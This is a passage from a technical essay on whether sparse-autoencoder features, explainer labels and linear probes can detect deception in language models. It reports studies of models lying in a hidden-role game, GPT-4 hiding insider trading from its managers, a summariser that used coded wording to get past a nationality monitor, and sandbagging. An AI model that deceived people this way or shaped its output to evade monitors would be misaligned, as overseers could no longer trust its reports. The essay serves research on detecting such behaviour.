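$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" passes the test as well as a probe for "true". In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, probes of this kind met the consistency condition but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Most had simply learned which sentences contained a negation.

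An explainer has less data than these probes, typically 40 passages instead of thousands of labelled sentences. But because it is a language model, it can use general knowledge to favour rules that a person might plausibly state. This helps it choose "import statements" over some strange rule that happens to fit the same passages. It also means that the explainer will often choose a familiar but wrong rule over an unfamiliar correct one.

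### Lies that no single word reveals

A combination of words can identify something that no single word identifies. Suppose a language model plays a game that secretly makes each player either a Snail or the Slugmaster, and the model then claims one of these roles to the other players. The opening rules mention both roles, so both words appear in every transcript. A researcher collects 100 transcripts, 25 for each combination of assigned and claimed role.

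| Assigned role | Claims "Snail" | Claims "Slugmaster" |
|---|---|---|
| Snail | 25 truths | 25 lies |
| Slugmaster | 25 lies | 25 truths |

The assigned role is "Slugmaster" in 25 of the 50 lies and 25 of the 50 truths, and so is the claimed role. A rule that uses only one of these words therefore classifies 50 of the 100 transcripts correctly, the same as guessing, while a rule that compares the two words classifies all of them correctly.

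Adding up separate weights for the two words does little to identify lies. Let $r$ be the assigned role and $c$ the claimed role, each equal to 1 for Snail and −1 for Slugmaster, so that a transcript is a lie when $rc = -1$. Swapping both roles reverses the sign of any score of the form $\alpha r + \beta c$, but doesn't change whether the transcript is a lie. Lies therefore rank above truths exactly as often as below them, and the AUROC is 0.5. A well-chosen threshold can still classify 75 transcripts correctly, by getting three of the four role combinations right.

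A network can compute the mismatch with only two neurons:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - r - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(r - c - 1)$$

This equals 1 for every lie and 0 for every truth. If a model computes something similar in an early layer, a later layer can have a single direction for "claim doesn't match role", which a linear probe could read and an SAE could turn into a feature. So the concept can have a simple representation inside the model even though no individual word indicates it.

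If an explainer received only the claims, half would be "I am a Snail" and half "I am the Slugmaster". It might reasonably label the feature "players stating their role", which would fail for the same reason as the label for the invented denial feature. With whole transcripts, it could write "the claimed role differs from the assigned role", which is short and correct. If the feature were also active on false denials about files, it would need a broader label, such as "contradicts information given earlier". A language model, unlike a program that counts words, can write and apply that label even though it mentions no particular words.

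Real transcripts are unlikely to be this balanced, since a Snail has little reason to pose as the Slugmaster. If Snails always told the truth and Slugmasters always lied, the assigned role alone would identify every lie. An explainer or a probe could then do as well with this simpler rule as with the correct one.

### The same words with different intent

Suppose the rules of the game include the line "The Slugmaster should stay hidden", and three models playing the Slugmaster each reply "I am a Snail." The mistaken model has lost track of its role. The instructed model obeys the line as an order, regardless of what the other players think. The strategic model expects the other players to vote it out if they learn its role.

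The three transcripts are identical, so an explainer that reads only the text can't tell which model wrote each one. This is consistent with the argument that a description always exists, because that argument applies to one fixed model at a time. Each model has its own function from tokens to activations, and the same sequence occurs with deceptive intent in the strategic model and with an honest mistake in another.

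Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) find the same ambiguity throughout research that describes AI failures in human terms. They write that a single behaviour could come from following unclear instructions, playing a role, applying a rule of thumb that training rewarded, or pursuing a real goal. They argue that many studies treat the behaviour as evidence of a goal without ruling out the other explanations.

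Datasets of lies partly avoid the problem by using information from outside the transcript. In one set of experiments, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the prompt tells the model to deceive and the model gives a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This excludes mistakes due to ignorance, but the label depends on the model's answers to other prompts, which an explainer reading activating text doesn't see. A reply can also meet this definition even if the model isn't trying to make anyone believe anything.

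Deceptive intent doesn't require a false statement either. The strategic Slugmaster could say "I'd vote for whoever has been quietest", which might mislead the others without being untrue. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some openly available models reliably deceive this way. A perfect description of false statements would therefore include some honest mistakes and leave out some deception.

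### Why sparsity favours recurring cues

Even if a model represents intent, an SAE may not have a feature for it. A theorem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason. The paper studies written reasoning, in which words such as "wait" recur while most of the text varies, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that comes with a recurring cue.

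They model an activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, $a$ is its strength, and $b\,g$ is everything about the behaviour that varies from case to case. The variable part $g$ is a random mixture of $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to $v_1$ and to each other. Its coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance $1/(k-1)$, so its average squared length is 1 however many directions there are. For false denials, $v_1$ might stand for "I did not", and $g$ for the subject of the denial and the circumstances behind it.

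An idealised SAE already has the right directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and only has to choose a coefficient $z_i$ for each. It minimises

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i z_i v_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, each coefficient can be chosen separately. Writing $x_i$ for the component of $h$ along $v_i$, the task is to minimise $(x_i - z)^2 + \lambda|z|$. For positive $z$ the derivative is $2(z - x_i) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = x_i - \lambda/2$. Negative values work the same way in reverse, and if $x_i$ lies between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$ the best choice is zero. The solution is

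$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

This operation, called soft thresholding, shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that were smaller than that to begin with.

The cue keeps a coefficient of $a - \lambda/2$, as long as $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. The other components have a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so they get smaller as the number of directions grows, while the threshold stays where it is. Measured in these standard deviations, the threshold is

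$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The expected sum of the squared coefficients for the variable part, which Ma and colleagues call its recovered energy, comes from integrating the part of the normal curve beyond the threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2 = 2b^2\big[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\phi(u)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $u$. Since $1-\Phi(u)$ is at most $\phi(u)/u$, the recovered energy is at most $b^2\Psi(u)$, where

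$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

Suppose the cue and the variable part are equally strong ($a = b$) and $\lambda$ is half of $b$. The cue keeps three quarters of its size, or 56% of its energy, however many other directions there are. The variable part fares much worse:

| Other directions ($k-1$) | Threshold $u$ | Upper bound on share of energy kept | Exact share kept | Average number of directions still active |
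|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 5 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 | 3 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 | 0.02 |

With 256 directions, the SAE almost always records only the cue. An explainer's label for the resulting "I did not" feature would then correctly describe that feature.

Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the $K$ largest coefficients. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for these. The expected share of the variable part's energy that survives is at most

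$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

If an SAE keeps 10 coefficients and there are 1,000 directions, this is about 17%.

The theorem covers only the choice of coefficients once the directions are fixed, but a real SAE has to learn its directions, which usually overlap. A large SAE might learn separate features for common kinds of lie, each with its own direction. The calculation also holds the total strength of the variable part constant as the number of directions grows. If each direction kept its strength instead, adding directions wouldn't push any of them below the threshold. Ma and colleagues offer the theorem only as motivation for their experiments, in which inserting a few words into ordinary text activated many supposed reasoning features.

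The most important assumption for intent is that the variable part has no preferred direction, so the cases share only the cue. If a model marked all its deceptive statements with one shared direction, the SAE would retain that direction under the same conditions as the cue. The theorem therefore shows that SAEs will tend to miss intent if the model spreads it thinly over many directions, not that they can't find a feature for it. A probe could still detect intent spread this way.

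### Intent and behaviour in other situations

The three Slugmasters would behave differently from one another if the game changed. This assumes that the mistaken model would otherwise tell the truth and that the strategic model always says whatever helps it win.

| Change to the game | Mistaken model claims | Instructed model claims | Strategic model claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Snail | Snail | Snail |
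| A reminder of its role just before it answers | Slugmaster | Snail | Snail |
| No line about staying hidden | Snail | Slugmaster | Snail |
| The Slugmaster wins if the others recognise it | Snail | Snail | Slugmaster |

Each change affects only one model. On this account, the whole pattern of its answers makes the third model deceptive, but activating text from the original game contains only the top row.

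Smith and colleagues defend such an account with a scale borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, and an opossum that plays dead reacts to a threat by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent is likely to think, and would play differently against a different opponent. They want deception detectors to catch the equivalent of bluffing, since developers can measure simpler kinds of misleading behaviour and adjust the training to deal with them.

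One of their examples is a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries could look the same whether the model planned this to hide what it was doing or had only picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

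This account draws on a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it does. An observer who knows two of a system's beliefs, goals and actions can often infer the third. The observer can usually assume that an animal has goals such as food and safety, but a language model's beliefs and goals may both be uncertain, and its only actions in a plain conversation are to produce more words.

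Changing the prompt can also change more than the researcher intended. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini represented about itself, in which case its answer was not a lie. Gemini almost always dropped more far-fetched roles, such as a secret agent guarding a bunker under the White House, when told to stop role-playing. A counterfactual test for intent therefore needs a separate check that the new prompt hasn't changed the model's beliefs.

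Levinstein and Herrmann reach a related conclusion by considering how beliefs are used. They imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them, since he invests according to his own forecasts. A probe's output can likewise be accurate and come entirely from a model's internal states without being something the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for an internal pattern to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses it, and it can be wrong. The second condition also partly concerns other situations, since it implies that the model's behaviour would change if the pattern did.

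*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds that a representation of belief should be coherent and should work uniformly across subjects, so that a representation found in one subject would also reveal the model's beliefs in another. The paper treats coherence and uniformity as matters of degree. It also acknowledges that many philosophical accounts of belief, unlike its own, don't require an internal representation.

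### Whether the model has a usable summary

A property can depend on what would happen in other situations and still have a detectable basis in the present one. Glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, but an engineer can look for cracks without dropping it. Similarly, a language model computes each answer from its current activations. If new rules would change the strategic Slugmaster's answer, they must first change its activations. The activations therefore contain information about the incentive, although that information may not be in one place or form anything like an intention.

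There are also reasons to expect models to develop useful summaries. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies. They are replying to critics who object to the idea that language models have beliefs because the models only predict the next token. They don't think models have to keep track of truth, because learning doesn't always favor accurate beliefs, or any beliefs. They think whether models do so is mainly a question for experiments.

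Angelou and Smith describe several ways a state such as intent might exist in a model. It might correspond to a single internal variable, as refusing a request seems to correspond to the refusal direction. It might instead be built from several simpler states, or exist in several overlapping versions. Or it might belong to the organisation of the whole model and not correspond to any particular part. They suggest looking for the abilities that strategic deception probably needs, such as modelling the user's beliefs and the model's own situation. Some of these could have simple representations even if deception as a whole does not.

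One commenter objected that Angelou and Smith were asking for too much. The commenter argued that refusal shows that at least some such states have usable representations, and that even locating a state in one half of the network would be progress. One of the two replied that the post might have given too little weight to a simple correspondence for deception, but still argued against assuming that one exists for every state of interest. The discussion also covered a model that tells people what they want to hear without representing it as true or false, which a detector for known falsehoods would miss.

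A signal can help detect deception without causing it. Smith and colleagues mention, for example, a possible feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones regardless of who makes them, which would be a helpful input to a lie detector. They also noted in 2025 that the most sophisticated deception then known in language models relied on reasoning that the models wrote out first. Such a written plan is a token pattern, so an explainer could find it if the passages were long enough.

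Recent tests give only limited support to the idea that researchers can already read such a summary. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read activations worked on models prompted to lie but did much worse on these 13. The 13 models may have had no common signal for lying, or the detectors may have learned a different signal.

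### Limits of principle and of method

If two passages are identical in everything an explainer receives, it can't tell them apart, however capable it is. A finite sample also can't guarantee that a label will hold on new text. If either a mistaken model or a strategic one could have written a transcript, more copies of that transcript won't show which one did.

These limits come from the evidence an explainer has, and researchers can give it better evidence. On Dennett's view, a model's text replies to every possible prompt would settle what it intends, as far as anything could. On the view that intent requires an internal representation, researchers would also have to intervene on the activations. A collection of passages on which a feature was active contains neither that full set of replies nor the results of interventions.

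Short windows, random negatives and prompts for a single concise pattern are faults of method. The preference for cues in Ma and colleagues' theorem is also a fault of method, since it depends on the sparsity penalty. An explainer could receive whole transcripts and pairs of prompts that differ only in what the model stands to gain. Developers of some models that describe activations also test whether the descriptions predict how the model being described would respond to a different prompt.

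Whether a model has a compact summary of intent is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from model to model. If a model has none, there is no feature to label, and better explainers won't help. If it has one, the length of the label shouldn't be an obstacle, since "says something it represents as false so that the user will believe it" is only about a dozen words. It is harder to show that this label fits the feature better than "confident first-person denials".

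## Experiments on whether features follow words or concepts

A feature that follows a concept should be active when the concept appears in unfamiliar wording and inactive when familiar wording appears without the concept. Researchers can test both by writing new text, and they can also steer the feature.

### Anthropic's features and the "coffin" re-test

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues presented some of the best early evidence that SAE features can follow concepts. Many of the features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet were active on the same idea in several languages, and in images as well as text. Some concerned safety, such as features for sycophantic praise and awareness of gender bias. Others were active both on code with security holes and on general discussion of such holes. A feature like that can't depend on a single word, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the model is planting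 a security hole or explaining how to avoid one.

These were selected examples, so they don't show how often features behave this well. In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues repeated the main steps on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" did well, activating on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

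A layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" actually followed the letters "coff". It was also active on "coffin", and suppressing it led the model to complete a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead. A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" was active on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on photographic exposure. These labels may well have fitted the passages the explainer received, since few texts mention coffins. Testing the "coff" feature only on text about drinks would not have revealed that its label was wrong.

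Other labels didn't show that a feature depended on context. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Labels were also little help in choosing between similar features. For each of the five coffee features in layer 18, the researchers wrote a list of ten terms to suit its label. Only two of the five features were the most active on their own lists.

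One abstract feature, labelled as regret, mourning and sadness, did work. It was active on suitable passages, and amplifying it turned a cheerful prompt about summer into a sorrowful story. But sadness has a large vocabulary of its own, which deceptive intent may lack.

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and did not report an overall failure rate. Their SAEs had about a thousandth as many features as Anthropic's largest, which may explain some of the failures. Their main experiments did not test a deception feature.

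### Injecting a few words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues, whose theorem suggests that sparsity favours recurring cues, tested features for reasoning more systematically. Researchers often look for such features by comparing a model's step-by-step reasoning with other text, but the two also differ in their stock phrases.

They took 1,000 passages of written reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text from the Pile, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation:

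$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The researchers took the top 100 features as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking measure. The 14 main configurations used two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. One dataset contained hard mathematics problems and the other questions on many subjects.

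Next, they found the words and short phrases on which each candidate feature was most active. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text, for example three tokens in a 64-token passage, and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the words, such as putting them at the start, scattering them or keeping some of their usual context. They classified each feature by the way that was most effective.

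The table below adds up the results of the 14 main configurations. Some features are counted more than once because they were candidates on both datasets. The third column gives the chance that a random altered passage activates the feature more than a random unaltered one at the lower limit of each class, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

| Class | Effect of the inserted words ($d$) | Chance at the lower limit | Share of 1,400 candidates |
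|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 0.71 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.56 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | – | 26% |

In each main configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. With the additional models and ranking measures, the range was 43% to 96%. These figures include weak effects: a feature at the bottom of the weak class is only slightly more active on the altered text, so it may mostly follow something else. The strongest class alone contained 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations, and as little as 1% in the smallest Gemma 2 model.

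Even a large effect doesn't prove that a feature follows only words. The phrase "let me check that again" is evidence that someone is reasoning, so a feature that tracked reasoning could become somewhat more active when it appeared. Activation on the altered text therefore needs to be compared with activation on real reasoning. For one Gemma 3 configuration, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe this as parity, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning.

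Comparing the two datasets gives separate evidence that many candidate features followed style. A feature for reasoning in general should rank near the top for both datasets, but only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were shared in each of the six Gemma 3 model-and-layer combinations.

### Searching for counterexamples

Inserting words can't rule out that a feature follows a longer pattern, such as a sentence structure. Ma and colleagues therefore used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to test up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration, 248 in total across the main configurations. Gemini received a feature's strongest tokens and some of its activating text, and proposed a pattern that the feature might follow. It then wrote five texts that used the pattern without any reasoning, and five that reworded the activating text but kept its reasoning.

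Let $m$ be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above $0.5m$, and a paraphrase counted if the feature's activation stayed below $0.05m$. Gemini could revise its hypothesis and try again for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three counterexamples of each kind. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

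None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. The 126 features tested in additional configurations also failed. Some features were clearly phrase detectors. One was equally active on "First, I need to" whether the writer was solving a problem or wiping a table. When Gemini reworded a math problem about sharing nine cookies among three friends, the feature was inactive, although the new version still included the calculation.

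Ma and colleagues set a strict standard by requiring a genuine feature to be active on reasoning, inactive on text that merely contained its phrases, and stable under paraphrase. Gemini had up to 50 attempts to find each kind of failure, and three of each were enough to end the search. If a feature missed only 10% of paraphrases and the attempts were independent, Gemini would still find at least three misses in 50 attempts about 89% of the time.

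However, most searches ended much sooner. An appendix gives the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of them needed at most two. It doesn't explain why it covers fewer than 248 features. A feature that misses 10% of paraphrases would miss at least three out of ten only about 7% of the time. Gemini's attempts weren't independent, since it could learn from earlier ones, but the short searches suggest that many of the features really were fragile.

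The published counterexamples are a bigger problem. One text "without reasoning" describes someone working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. In another, a person hiding from guards plans to escape through a ventilation shaft. A feature that followed everyday planning would correctly activate on both. Some paraphrases removed the reasoning as well as the wording. In one, a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI became a flat statement about where the risks are greatest. Gemini both wrote these texts and gave the verdicts.

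The experiment needed a positive control, a feature already known to follow a concept, to check that such a feature could pass the same procedure. Neither the paper nor its appendices include one. The well-behaved coffee feature in Llama would have been a good candidate, but it might have failed too. Ronge and colleagues found it inactive on "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema", so it might not have activated on a paraphrase that relied on such words. Without a control, "none of 248" could reflect either a lack of reasoning features or a test that almost no feature could pass.

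Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing two kinds of text. They don't rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that the model spreads over many features or represents nonlinearly. They also amplified three features, testing each on two benchmarks. Accuracy was unchanged in one case and fell in the other five, once from 37.9% to 13.6%, but they don't treat this as a reliable sign of what the features represent.

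### From reasoning to safety concepts

The selection method applies most directly to safety concepts such as deception. A researcher who looks for deception features by comparing lies with honest text will also find features for anything else that differs between the two. For example, if the lies come from prompts that order the model to deceive, the top features may respond to the wording of that order. Ma and colleagues mention a similar pattern for refusal, where other researchers found features that influenced whether a model refused but also correlated with particular refusal phrases.

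The proportions probably don't carry over to deception. Written reasoning has unusually regular phrases, and the passages were too short to contain most long arguments or changes of mind. Deception may have fewer stock phrases, in which case inserting words would activate fewer of the candidate features. The features that didn't activate wouldn't necessarily represent deception, since they could follow a topic, a role or an emotional tone.

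The counterexample tests would also need to keep the facts around a lie the same when paraphrasing it, because otherwise the paraphrase might not be a lie. The texts without deception should include honest statements in the same words as the lies, as with the invented denial feature.

### Deception labels in a game of hidden roles

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined what existing deception features do while a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by being elected. They gave the model a prewritten transcript of five rounds and told it that it was the hidden leader. In the sixth round, the other players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. In one version, the sides were Snails and Slugs, the source of the Slugmaster example in the previous section.

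All 38 models in the study lied about their side at least once, in some cases with an explicit plan. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning included "The safest approach is to say you're Liberal" when it was on the other side.

The researchers then searched Gemma 2's public SAE features for labels such as "deception" and "falsehood". Most of the features they found, including those labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation", were inactive in most examples of lying. Only feature 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. This result is less clear because an appendix describes the betrayal, political falsehood and secrecy features as all "consistently flagged", though that may refer to the keyword search and not to the lies.

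A feature for text about deception should be inactive on "I am a Liberal", so inactivity doesn't prove that a label was wrong. But the result shows that an auditor who searches labels for "deception" may end up watching features that are inactive when the model lies.

Feature 5665 may not track lying either. The prompt is called "Secret Agenda", refers to secret loyalties and says that all roles are hidden, so it could activate a feature for secrecy before the model answers. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no comparison with a model that answers honestly in the same game. If the feature were just as active when the model was honest, it would be tracking the game's subject rather than lying.

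The steering test used Llama 3.3 70B and a dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire that can set a feature anywhere from −1 (suppressed) to +1 (maximum). The researchers tried more than 100 features related to deception, identity, scheming and concealment. The model kept claiming to be a Snail even when they suppressed features labelled as deception. When they adjusted the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at both ends of the scale. By contrast, suppressing a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

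An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented lying, but it also made the output much less coherent. Maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Maximising one labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. So at least one feature with a deception label did have some influence on lying, though maximising it led to more lies.

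The banana comparison shows that the dashboard could suppress a topic, but it isn't a fair test of whether a behaviour has a feature. A model can stop mentioning bananas just by avoiding certain words, but to stop lying in this game it has to give a different answer to a direct question, which would probably lose it the game. The prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lie may depend on features for following instructions or winning games, which there is no reason to label as deception. A behaviour that researchers can already steer, such as refusal, would have been a better comparison.

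The study is a pilot, done without a computing budget. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so lying at least once is weak evidence about the models with the most trials. The rates of lying also varied, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. The researchers lost some of their records when a hosting service closed. They acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about spontaneous deception because the models were told to win. The lies may also be role-play, like those of a model asked to play a spy.

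They also examined insider trading, using 149 prompts based on an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used inside information and hid this from its managers. They sorted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's replies by whether it carried out the trade, found a trade without making it, or did neither, which they counted as a refusal. They looked for the features whose average activation differed most between trades and refusals. Plots of all the features together showed separate clusters for the two groups.

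The top features were labeled with topics and formats: "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A reply that places an order would normally contain a quantity and trading code, while a refusal would not, so these features could separate the groups without tracking ethics or deception. The groups also differ in whether the model traded, not in whether it lied about trading. An honest trader's legal order might well activate the same features, although DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that they capture ethical decision-making.

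### Features for passages instead of tokens

One response to these results is to train SAEs differently. A standard SAE has to rebuild the activation at each token, so it gains from recording which word is there. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead trained SAEs on whole passages, or chunks, of 32 to 512 tokens. They average the activations $h_t$ over a chunk of $L$ tokens and give the SAE only the average:

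$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t$$

Averaging reduces the weight of isolated words. In a chunk of $L$ tokens, a direction with strength $a$ at one token and zero elsewhere contributes $a/L$ to the average, while a direction with strength $a$ at every token contributes $a$. In a 128-token chunk, the signal from a single "wait" would need to be 128 times as strong as a signal present throughout to contribute as much.

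Their Mean-Chunk SAE rebuilds the average of the chunk it receives. Their Cross-Chunk SAE receives the average $\mu_A$ of one chunk and predicts the average $\mu_B$ of the chunk next to it, with an error of

$$\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2$$

The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the SAE can succeed only by using what they have in common. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines both tasks.

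For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a standard SAE and a Temporal SAE, a design by Bhalla and colleagues that rewards continuity from one token to the next. A Temporal SAE still rebuilds single tokens, but its training also pushes a fifth of its features to take similar values on neighbouring tokens. If $u_i$ holds those features' values at one token and $v_i$ their values at the token before, the added loss for matching them is

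$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}$$

averaged with the same loss in the other direction. The constant $\tau$ is 0.1. The loss is small when each token's features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of other tokens in the batch.

All the SAEs had 65,536 features and used the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an openly available model from Alibaba. The researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and had a language model examine ten passages that activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule explained. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for the standard SAE and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE.

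Another test measured how well an SAE's features could match a passage to its neighbour among 749 candidates when the two shared few words. The correct passage was in the top five 77.0% of the time with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% with the Temporal SAE. This is good evidence of features that don't depend on exact wording. But neighbouring passages often share a topic, so the same training could favour a feature for securities regulation over one for lying about a trade.

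The test closest to Ma and colleagues' work covered five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (abandoning one approach for another). For each kind, Wang and colleagues chose one feature, fixed a threshold, and tested the feature on rewritten passages. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the usual cue, "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses that word in its ordinary sense. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of backtracking passages without cues, and both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

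Wang and colleagues' overall score averages the share of cue-free reasoning that a feature detects and the share of cue-only text that it correctly ignores. A feature that was never active would score 50%. The standard SAE scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. The Temporal SAE's score implies that its features were active on at least 48% of the cue-only passages. So although the Temporal SAE detected the most reasoning in the original passages, continuity between neighbouring tokens didn't stop its features from depending on cues.

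These results are consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding. A feature that misses a third of cue-free backtracking would soon fail a search that needs only three such misses, but it could still be useful. Wang and colleagues measured how often features fail on a set of rewrites, which is more informative for an auditor than knowing whether any failures exist. They also showed that the same test can give very different results for different kinds of SAE, a comparison the original experiment didn't make.

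Wang and colleagues tested no safety concepts, and averaging could make deception easier or harder to detect. If a model represents its intention throughout a deceptive reply, the average over the reply would preserve it. If the signal appears only at the word "no" in a long and otherwise honest answer, averaging would weaken it just as it weakens "wait". The model also processed each chunk on its own, so a false denial would look honest if the fact it contradicted lay outside the chunk. Wang and colleagues mention that Der, Kamath and Thompson average activations over whole turns of a conversation, which suits a deceptive reply better than averaging over a passage of fixed length.

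## Probe experiments on deception

Most of the features labelled as related to deception were inactive while a model lied in the hidden-role game. The model may have had no usable representation of its lie, or it may have had one that the labels didn't identify. Probes can help decide between these possibilities because they don't require anyone to find or name a feature first.

### How a deception probe works

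Many of the experiments build on a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. The model receives one of two instructions: "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers then insert the same reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", so the two examples differ only in the instruction.

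The probe reads the activation $x_t$ at every token of the reply except the last five. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still turn out true or false, so the probe can't learn to recognise a finished falsehood. Training chooses weights $w$ and an offset $c$ so that

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x_t + c)}}$$

is close to 1 after the deceptive instruction and close to 0 after the honest one. With $y_t$ as the correct answer, 1 or 0, it minimises

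$$-\sum_t \big[y_t\log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training data.

To judge a new reply of $T$ tokens, researchers usually average the token scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w\cdot x_t + c) = w\cdot\bar{x} + c$$

Averaging a linear probe's token scores is the same as scoring the average activation $\bar x$, so a single deceptive word in a long honest reply counts for little. Using the highest token score avoids this, but one unusual token can then cause a false alarm. Other probes use only the last token of the reply, or the model's answer to an added question such as "Did you lie?"

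Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on test sets that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The training replies were short facts, so the probe can't have learned words about trading from them. But it could have learned to detect anything that the word "deceptive" changes in the model, such as whether the model is playing a role.

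The method performed worse when Natarajan and colleagues used it on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the Llama 3.3 70B used for the original probes. The average AUROC across ten datasets was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

### Sarcasm, recitals and translations

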